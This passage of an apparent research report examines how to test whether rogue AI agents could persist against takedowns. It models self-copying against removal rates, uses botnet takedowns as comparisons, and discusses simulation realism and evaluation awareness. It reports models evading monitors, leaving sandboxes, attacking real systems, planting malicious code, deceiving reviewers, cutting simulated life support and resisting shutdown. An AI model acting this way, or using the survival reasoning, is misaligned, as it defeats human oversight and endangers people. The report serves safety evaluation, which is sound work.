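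Tests with human defenders are also hard to repeat. An analyst who has watched ten runs will recognise the agent's habits in the eleventh, while using a new analyst for every run adds differences in skill. Direct comparisons between humans and AI may become easier. Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* reports the launch of a commercial range where security teams can compare the two, but Cloud Range released no results or prices at launch.

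A sensible compromise would copy how real organisations work. A script could watch every run and pass suspicious cases to an AI defender, and human analysts could take over in a small sample of runs. If agents survive much less often against the humans, the cheaper defenders are too weak.

A defender, whether scripted or human, should see only what its real counterpart would see. A METR researcher standing in for a rogue model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A developer can often read its own model's written reasoning, but a provider that rents a server to a stranger normally can't, so giving that reasoning to a defender playing the provider would make takedowns look too easy.

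### A model of copies and removals

When an agent copies itself, its survival depends on whether copies appear faster than defenders remove them. The simplest description is a birth-death model. In this model, each copy makes new copies at an average rate of b per day, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate of d per day. Both rates are constant, and what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others.

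Let q be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or copying, with probability b/(b + d). After copying there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So:

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. The line is certain to die out eventually if b is no greater than d. If b is greater than d, it dies out with probability d/b, and the lines from n independent copies all die out with probability (d/b)ⁿ.

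Suppose the copying rate b is 0.12 per day and the removal rate d is 0.10 per day, so that defenders remove a copy after ten days on average. A population that starts with one copy has an 83% chance of eventually dying out. The chance is about 40% if it starts with five copies and about 3% if it starts with twenty. A small advantage in copying speed therefore improves the odds of survival much more for twenty copies than for one.

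A test lasts only t days, though. The chance that one copy and all its descendants die out in that time is d(G − 1)/(bG − d), where G = e^((b − d)t) is the factor by which the average number of copies changes over the t days. The table compares the earlier example with a population that copies itself more slowly than defenders remove it.

| Starting copies | b | d | All gone within 30 days | All gone eventually |
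|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 16% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 34% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1% | 100% |

Twenty copies that are certain to die out in the end would still survive a month-long test 99% of the time. A tester who recorded only survival could not tell them from twenty copies that will probably last. Counting the copies each day would help a lot, because by day 30 the growing population would average about 36 copies and the shrinking one about 11. The tester can also estimate b and d directly from the dates when copies appear and disappear.

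The independence assumption is the weakest part of the model. Suppose all the copies pay for their servers from one bank account, and each month there is a 30% chance that the bank freezes it and no copy can replace it in time. Then the chance of surviving a month is at most 70%, and the chance of lasting a year is at most about 1%, however many copies there are. Testers should therefore freeze a shared account in at least some runs, because closing servers one at a time would never expose the copies' dependence on it.

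The rates won't stay constant either. A growing population uses up the easy targets and the cheap servers, which lowers b. (Palisade's public projection leaves this out because it assumes unlimited targets.) Defenders who examine one copy may learn how to find others, which would raise d. In the example, raising d from 0.10 to 0.12 is enough to make eventual extinction certain.

### Removal rates from botnet takedowns

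Nobody has a record of rogue agents being hunted over months, so testers have to use removal rates from other cases. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, are the best-documented case. Their operators control the infected machines through command servers, which companies and police forces try to shut down.

Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) announced a campaign against TrickBot on 12 October, after a US court granted an order. By 18 October, the company and its partners had taken down 62 of the 69 servers they first identified and 58 of the 59 that the operators tried to add, according to SecurityWeek. The total, 120 of 128, rounds to the 94% reported in Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020).

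If removals came at a steady rate, 7 of 69 servers surviving for six days implies a d of about 0.38 a day, nearly four times the rate in the example above. For an agent to keep growing in number at that rate of removal, each copy would have to make another roughly every two and a half days.

The length of the campaign matters as much as its intensity. Suppose an agent has twenty independent copies with a b of 0.12, and defenders remove them at the TrickBot rate. After six days, about four copies would remain on average, and the chance that the defenders had removed them all would be only about 4%. If they could keep up the same rate for four weeks, the chance would be about 99%. A defender who stops after a successful first week could leave enough copies for the agent to recover.

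TrickBot's history supports this caution. Intel 471, a threat intelligence company, thought at the time that TrickBot was unlikely to be shut down without successful law enforcement action. It expected the operators could rebuild with new infections even if defenders cleaned every infected machine. In November 2021, more than a year after Microsoft's campaign, TrickBot was still active enough to help another botnet return.

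In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of the Emotet botnet's infrastructure from the inside. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) puts its size at several hundred servers, while Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021) says the authorities took over at least 700. In April, the authorities also removed Emotet from the infected computers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that Emotet returned almost ten months after the takedown because TrickBot had begun installing it on machines TrickBot already controlled.

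Emotet regrew quickly at first. CISO MAG (2021) cites abuse.ch, a group that tracks malware, which counted 8 active command servers one day and 14 the next. At that daily growth rate, Emotet would have been back to 700 servers within another week. But the researchers who followed it most closely said it didn't seem large, and The Record predicted it would struggle to reach its old size in the coming months. One day's growth from a very small base is a poor estimate of b.

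Even the ten-month gap is hard to interpret, because a botnet can go quiet without being taken down. Sophos (2021) points out that Emotet had also gone quiet from February to July 2020, apparently by its operators' choice. In a recovery test, the tester can check whether a silent agent has been eliminated or is waiting, which outside observers of a real botnet often can't do.

These cases suggest that a realistic test should vary the removal rate over time. Emotet operated for more than six years, though it may have lost individual servers, before the January takedown removed nearly all of it in a week. A tester could set a low background rate for most of the month, then run a coordinated campaign with a removal rate of around 0.4 a day. The campaign could end after a week in some runs and continue in others.

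The analogy with botnets fails in several ways, some of which favour the defenders and others the agent. TrickBot's and Emotet's servers did not reproduce. People added new ones, so a botnet could recover even after losing every server. A rogue agent with no human partners would have nobody to restart it once its last copy was gone, although someone else who held the same weights could start another. However, police could not arrest the agent as they can a botnet's operators.

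The hardware also differs. A command server can be an ordinary cheap computer, while most capable AI models need graphics processors and large files of weights. An agent would therefore need more time and money for each replacement than the TrickBot operators did. However, it could respond to a takedown at any hour and in many places at once, without waiting for a small criminal team to work through the problem.

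### Whether real takedowns would be hard

People disagree about which part of a rogue agent's operation defenders could cut off. One view is that defenders would struggle to stop its crimes but could relatively easily stop it from paying for computing, because fraud has many victims and methods, while an agent that wants to grow has to keep buying time on specialised processors. Another argument for this view is that governments alarmed enough to slow AI development together could probably also agree to restrict what rogue agents can buy.

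The opposing view is that processors are already too widely spread for this to work completely. One participant in the debate reported renting three machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors, without an identity check. Some countries might also keep loose rules to attract business that stricter countries turn away. If many small groups of agents made different choices and shared nothing, defenders might never find the last of them, much as authorities have struggled to eliminate some insurgencies and hacker networks.

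People who think complete removal would be very difficult also tend to accept that defenders could limit the size of a rogue population and shut it out of most of the world's processors. The two sides therefore disagree partly about where to set the pass mark, again. Removing 94% of an agent's servers would count as a success if the aim is to keep it small, but not if the aim is to eliminate it.

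The effectiveness of payment controls also depends on the size of the agent's model. If a leading model's weights take up five terabytes after compression, one copy would need at least 63 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which means eight machines with eight processors each. At a dollar an hour per processor, those machines would cost about $1,500 a day, and relatively few sellers could supply them. Payment controls could be very effective against such an agent. They would be much less effective against an agent that runs on a single processor, and would do almost nothing against the worm built by Guan and colleagues, because it stole its computing power.

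A tester could examine this dispute by comparing three sets of runs. In the first, every mock provider would verify identities and share abuse reports. In the second, one small provider in twenty would skip the checks. In the third, the network would include poorly secured machines that the agent could take over. If the agent survived only when the careless provider was available, the result would support payment controls, but only if every provider applied them. If it survived just as well on hijacked machines, closing accounts would matter less than securing and cleaning those machines.

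## Whether results in a simulation carry over to the world

Suppose an agent survives a month of staged takedowns in 12 of 20 runs. That result describes how the agent did against one set of simulated defenders, customers and providers. To judge whether it would also last a month on the open internet, a reader needs to ask three questions:

- Does the test cover the abilities that persistence requires?
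- Does the environment behave like the real one?
- Do scores on the test predict what happens outside it?

A test may predict real-world results badly because it leaves something out or because it simulates something unrealistically. A cyber range might copy a company's network perfectly but omit the bills an agent would have to pay. A mock economy might cover earning, hiding and recovery, but include a bank that accepts any claim the agent makes. Even a test that seems complete and realistic may predict badly because it differs from the real world in a way that nobody thought to check.

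### Errors in both directions

In AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, agents start outside a simulated company and must gain administrative control of its research network. AISI did not plant a route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

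Several features made the range easier to attack than a real network. It had automated protection, but no security staff or AI defenders responded to intrusions. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines.

But the range's simulated network might be more secure than many companies' live networks, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the results weren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Evading such a team is closer to what a persistent agent would have to do.

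A persistence test can have weak defenders and gullible customers, which make survival too easy, and also lack opportunities that exist in the real world, which makes it too hard. Missing opportunities are harder to notice, because a tester sees only that the agent failed. Few people building a mock cloud provider would think to include a customer as careless as the one whose open workspace OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face attack. RepliBench showed that refusals also lower the score.

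These errors can cancel out, and correcting only one of them can then make the overall estimate less accurate. Suppose an agent on the real internet would have a 60% chance of covering its costs and, if it did, a 20% chance of surviving the month's takedowns, or 12% overall. A simulation with too few customers and weak defenders might reverse the two figures and also give 12%. If the testers then made the defenders realistic but did not add customers, the estimate would fall to 4%.

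Careful testing before release can fail to predict later behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company had been worried about long runs with network access, which are hard to examine in a day. A month-long persistence test would be better suited to examining them.

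### How testers detect evaluation awareness

An accurate environment can still give misleading results if the agent recognises it as a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

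Testers can also use outside judges to assess how recognisable a test is. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to shut down into records of AI agents at work and checked whether seven models complied. Some records came from two standard benchmarks, and others from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Two other models then estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to be a test.

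| Source of the records | Score before the request | Score with the request | Models' failure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (benchmark) | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (benchmark) | 0.973 | 0.975 | 3.6% |
| SWE-chat (real sessions) | 0.430 | 0.788 | 1.4% |

The judges rated almost everything as likely to be a test. They gave even genuine conversations in a separate collection an average score of 0.807, so a score of 0.788 doesn't mean that the transcript had a 79% chance of being a test. The tests built from real sessions looked about as natural as ordinary use, but the benchmark tests looked less natural.

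The shutdown request was the main giveaway in the real sessions, raising the average score by 0.358. Takedowns could have the same effect in a persistence test, particularly if they always come weekly, and irregular dates would be less suspicious. A long history may also help, because the judges' scores fell from 0.85 for requests early in a session to 0.74 for those near the end, after the judges had seen more genuine work.

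Outside judges measure how recognisable a test is, which is a proxy for whether the tested model recognised it. Reading the model's reasoning is more direct. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, October 2026) reports on agents that ran the life support of a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four. In its recorded reasoning, xAI's Grok 4.7 called the setting a simulation before anything unusual had happened in 75% of episodes, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6 under the same instructions.

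Counts like these can miss a model that recognises the test without writing it down. OpenAI has found that models in the Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although mostly in tests that instructed them to. Researchers also can't make these counts when a model doesn't return its reasoning to them, as with GPT-5.6, which used reasoning in every episode of the life-support study but returned none of it.

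Testers can also interrupt a run and ask the model what it believes, but the answer depends on how they ask. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 during replays of the PyPI run whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question included a promise that the operators wouldn't read the answer.

Anthropic also used tools for interpreting a model's internal activity, including one that translates it into text. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of them, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's explanations can be made up. No single method is reliable enough to show that a model did not know it was being tested.

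### Whether realism helps, and what awareness changes

More realistic tests can be harder to recognise, as the scores for real developers' sessions suggest, but removing every clue is difficult. Habdank put substantial work into making the habitat plausible, but Grok 4.7 still usually identified it as a simulation. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of its research. AISI had taken initial countermeasures against this.

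The difference between the two Grok models also suggests that simulations may have to become more realistic to keep newer models from detecting them more often. Agents in 2027 could detect a simulated internet that convinced those of early 2026. This makes it harder to compare models over time, because a change in behaviour may come from a change in whether the model detected the simulation.

Noticing that it is in a simulation can make a model more cautious or less. Some models in RepliBench refused after noticing, but another model might decide that nobody can get hurt and do things it would otherwise avoid. Habdank also cites earlier work on open-weight reasoning models in which mentioning a test had only a limited effect on behaviour.

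The life-support study tested what models do under pressure after they call the setting a simulation. From the seventh four-hour shift, the agent received messages arguing that keeping the crew alive was not its job. When the instructions presented the channel for these messages as the agent's own commission, Grok 4.7 cut life support in all six episodes. In five of them, it had already called the setting a simulation. Doing so did not stop the harmful act, but because all six episodes ended the same way, the results don't show whether it made the act more likely.

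Grok 4.6 rarely mentioned a simulation, yet it also kept life support off to the end in all ten episodes when given the same kind of message through the same kind of channel. A model therefore did not need to be aware of the simulation to do this. But the messages claimed that the habitat was a rehearsal and that the crew were part of the exercise. Anyone who cites these episodes as evidence that a model would kill real people has to allow that the model may have believed the messages.

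How much it matters that an agent knows it is in a simulation depends on what the tester wants to measure. If the agent treats a persistence test as a game and tries hard to win, its score can still be good evidence of its ability, but would be poor evidence of whether it would try to persist when it thought the consequences were real.

### When models mistake the internet for a test

In two of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 and the internal research model made the opposite error. They kept describing what they found as simulated even after reaching the real internet. It was reasonable for them to start out believing they were in a simulation, because their prompts said they had no internet access.

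During the PyPI run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether it was real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of a task.

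Anthropic's internal research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed that stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

No simulated internet can be more realistic than the real one, so better copies will not by themselves stop a model from saying that it is in a test. What the tester tells the model and what the model has learned to expect from its training also affect whether it says this. If the tester in a persistence test tells the agent at the start that it is in a simulation, the agent's later statements about being in one would be particularly hard to interpret.

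To find out what caused the behaviour, Anthropic edited the records of the runs and let the models continue from there. For example, it added evidence that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as it had without the evidence. Mythos 5, the research model and Claude Opus 4.7 needed different corrections.

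| Model | What it said about its target | What reliably stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | A blunt statement that the server was live on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a company | Text inserted into its reasoning saying that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | An instruction that access was prohibited |

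Even the blunt statement only stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission, and evidence that the company was genuine made almost no difference because the model already believed that.

### Reading harmful acts as inclination

Anthropic later regretted claiming that the models had believed they were in a simulation, because it had based the claim solely on what the models said they believed. The same caution applies to what models say in simulated tests, even though "this is only a test" is true there.

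Anthropic built a simulation with the main features of its own incidents and AISI's July incident. Agents faced a cyber exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 thought the machines were real but the people it met were bots or actors.

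These results fit two explanations. The models may have acted because they correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt. Or they may have been inclined to finish the task anyway, and settled on the belief that allowed them to continue. The real incidents give some support to the second explanation, because Mythos 5's belief was wrong and strong evidence against it didn't change what the model did. But counting harmful acts in a simulation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

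Runs in which a model writes that it believes the people and machines are real and harms them anyway would be the most informative, but this experiment produced none. Their absence is mildly reassuring about the newer models, though a model whose reasoning is biased towards calling things fake would produce the same result. Testers can learn more by changing what the model has reason to believe, as Anthropic did with the edited records, and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

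The absolute rates in Anthropic's simulation are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In AISI's July evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, about a quarter of the 82% rate in the simulation. The two figures count different acts in different conditions, and AISI's runs weren't independent. Still, 82% would have been far off as a forecast of what Mythos 5 would do in an ordinary cyber evaluation.

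### AISI's simulated supply-chain attack

In September 2026, AISI published a test that simulated everything outside the agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks were outside the scope of the exercise, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers.

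The scenario closely resembles the July incident. In both, agents invented developers, used them to argue against people who had correctly identified a problem, and offered malicious code to an open-source project. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the agent in the simulation began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. That summary could have had a similar effect to the faulty prompts in July, which made the task look impossible.

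AISI also said that information from prior incidents was valuable for assessing models, so it seems likely that it based the scenario at least partly on July's events. However, neither Help Net Security nor Punto Informatico describes the scenario as a reconstruction.

If so, the test shows that a simulation can reproduce the kind of behaviour seen on the real internet, but it is much weaker evidence that the rates carry over. GPT-5.6 Sol was in both evaluations and took unsanctioned actions in 1 of its 35 runs in July. That result is compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 15%, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 6.3% from the simulation. The July figure also counts any unsanctioned action, while the simulation figure counts only complete attacks. Mythos 5 would be more useful for this comparison because it took most of the unsanctioned actions in July, but the reported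 results cover only OpenAI's models.

The completion rate also depends on how the simulated people behave. In the attack that Punto Informatico describes, the reviewer was fooled into approving the malicious code, but the real maintainer in July refused it. If AISI had used a more suspicious reviewer, the 29.2% might have been lower without any change in Astra's behaviour. The share of runs in which an agent tried to deceive a reviewer would measure its inclination better than the share in which it succeeded.

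Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have said no, so the automated reply may have raised the attack rate. But it also revealed a real weakness, because companies do leave agents running with nobody available to answer.

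AISI then clarified the instructions, limiting the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions do not fully explain the attacks. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of the results and concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

The July incident doesn't show what the agents would have done if they had been sure the targets were real. AISI could not be certain when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting on the real internet, and it described its early analysis as mixed.

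### What a limited number of runs can rule out

A test could miss a rare success even if the environment were perfect and the agent suspected nothing. If an agent has a chance p of surviving each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 9.5% chance of surviving each run would still fail 30 runs in a row 5% of the time, so 30 straight failures can't rule out a survival rate of nearly one in ten at the usual 95% confidence level.

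If none of n runs succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The table gives the number of runs a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once. The costs assume $864 per run, the earlier estimate for a month-long run without AI defenders.

| True rate | Chance of missing it in 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of one sighting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 | $25,000 |
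| 5% | 21% | 59 | $51,000 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 | $258,000 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 | $2.6 million |
| 6 in 141,006 | 99.9% | About 70,400 | $61 million |

The last row uses the six runs with incidents that Anthropic first found among 141,006. This gives a sense of scale, though it is not a true failure rate, for the reasons given earlier. A tester who did 1,000 runs from a typical mixture of those evaluations would have only about a 4% chance of seeing a similar incident.

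Rare successes matter more for persistence than for most abilities. If each of 100 rogue agents had an independent 1% chance of establishing itself, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. A developer who ran 30 tests of such an agent would have a 74% chance of seeing no survivors, and might wrongly declare the model safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions, in a note added on 9 September, that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

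Testers need fewer runs if they concentrate on situations in which the behaviour is likely. Anthropic didn't need 70,000 runs to see harmful acts once it had built exercises with no permitted solution. But to calculate an overall rate, testers have to know how often such situations arise. If one run in 1,000 involves an impossible task and an open connection, and a model misbehaves in 30% of those, the overall rate is about one in 3,300. If one run in 50 does, the rate is about one in 167. Anthropic doesn't know how often these conditions occur in ordinary use.

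Short replays also leave it unclear whether a model would eventually stop. When Anthropic replayed a run from the point where its internal research model recognised a real company, the model stopped its attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each later stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if it would never stop in most replays, running them for longer would make little difference. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and only longer runs could show it.

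### Checking a simulation against reality

Testers can check a simulation by recreating a known incident, putting the same model in it, and seeing whether the model does roughly what it did in the original. Anthropic's simulation passes part of this check, because Mythos 5 behaved worst in it and also caused most of the trouble in AISI's July evaluation. But Anthropic designed the scenario around those events, so some agreement is unsurprising.

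The simulation was less predictive for Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs. Opus 4.7 committed severe harm in 22% of simulated runs, less often than Opus 4.8 (39%) or Sonnet 4.6 (27%), neither of which appears in Anthropic's four incidents. Opus 4.7 may have had more opportunity to cause real harm, because all four of the runs in which it attacked the company used the exercise whose fictional company shared a name with a real one. A simulation can therefore rank models correctly by their inclination to cause harm and still fail to predict which one will cause the next incident.

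Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its current models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. This is evidence about one possible cause of the attack, but it doesn't validate the simulation, because OpenAI's models carried out the real attack. Running those models in the simulation would be a fairer check.

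Tests rebuilt from past incidents can also mislead because developers may have trained newer models to avoid the behaviour in well-known cases. Such a model may pass the rebuilt test without being any safer elsewhere. Testers could keep some incidents out of both the simulation's design and the model's training, then see whether the finished simulation predicts them. AISI has also pointed out that a full assessment has to find failures that no earlier model has shown, which rebuilding old cases cannot do.

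Authorised live tests could provide better comparisons for takedown recovery. A tester could run the same agent in the simulation and with a cloud provider that had agreed to close the agent's accounts without warning. Comparing overall survival rates would be slow, because twenty live runs would give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points and so reveal only a large discrepancy.

Comparing individual steps would be more efficient than comparing whole runs. With weekly takedowns and an 80% chance of recovering from each, 20 live runs would produce about 59 recovery attempts, because some agents would fail before the last takedown. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error for the recovery rate would be about 10 points. The tester could also measure how long the provider took to notice the agent, and adjust the simulated defenders to match. These comparisons wouldn't validate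 the simulated fraud victims, since people who have consented to a test respond differently from real victims.

Testers can change the features they can't check against reality, one at a time, and see how much the result changes. AISI could fix the router in Zero Energy and rerun the test, then add a security team and run it again. If agents still succeeded in nearly every run, the missing features would matter less. If agents succeeded far less often with the security team added, any claim about real companies would depend on how good their security teams are.

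Biyani and colleagues showed that one feature of a test can have a large effect on its results. In their main experiment, agents could check whether a shutdown request came from a trusted operator. Without that check, failure to comply on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Some apparent resistance may therefore have been doubt about who sent the request. That doubt can be sensible, since agents may obey fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 that were hidden in files and other data.

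Letting agents check whether a request was genuine did not remove all the resistance. In the tests built from real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. A persistence test needs a similar check, because an agent that ignores a warning about its account could be resisting a takedown or mistaking the message for a scam.

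Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. Identity checks might have little effect if agents can avoid them through a careless provider, whose presence might in turn make little difference without the checks. Testing every on/off combination takes four sets of runs for two features and 1,024 for ten, so testers can examine only the combinations that seem most important. Testers should also publish their prediction for a live test before running it, because they could otherwise too easily adjust the simulation afterwards to match the result.
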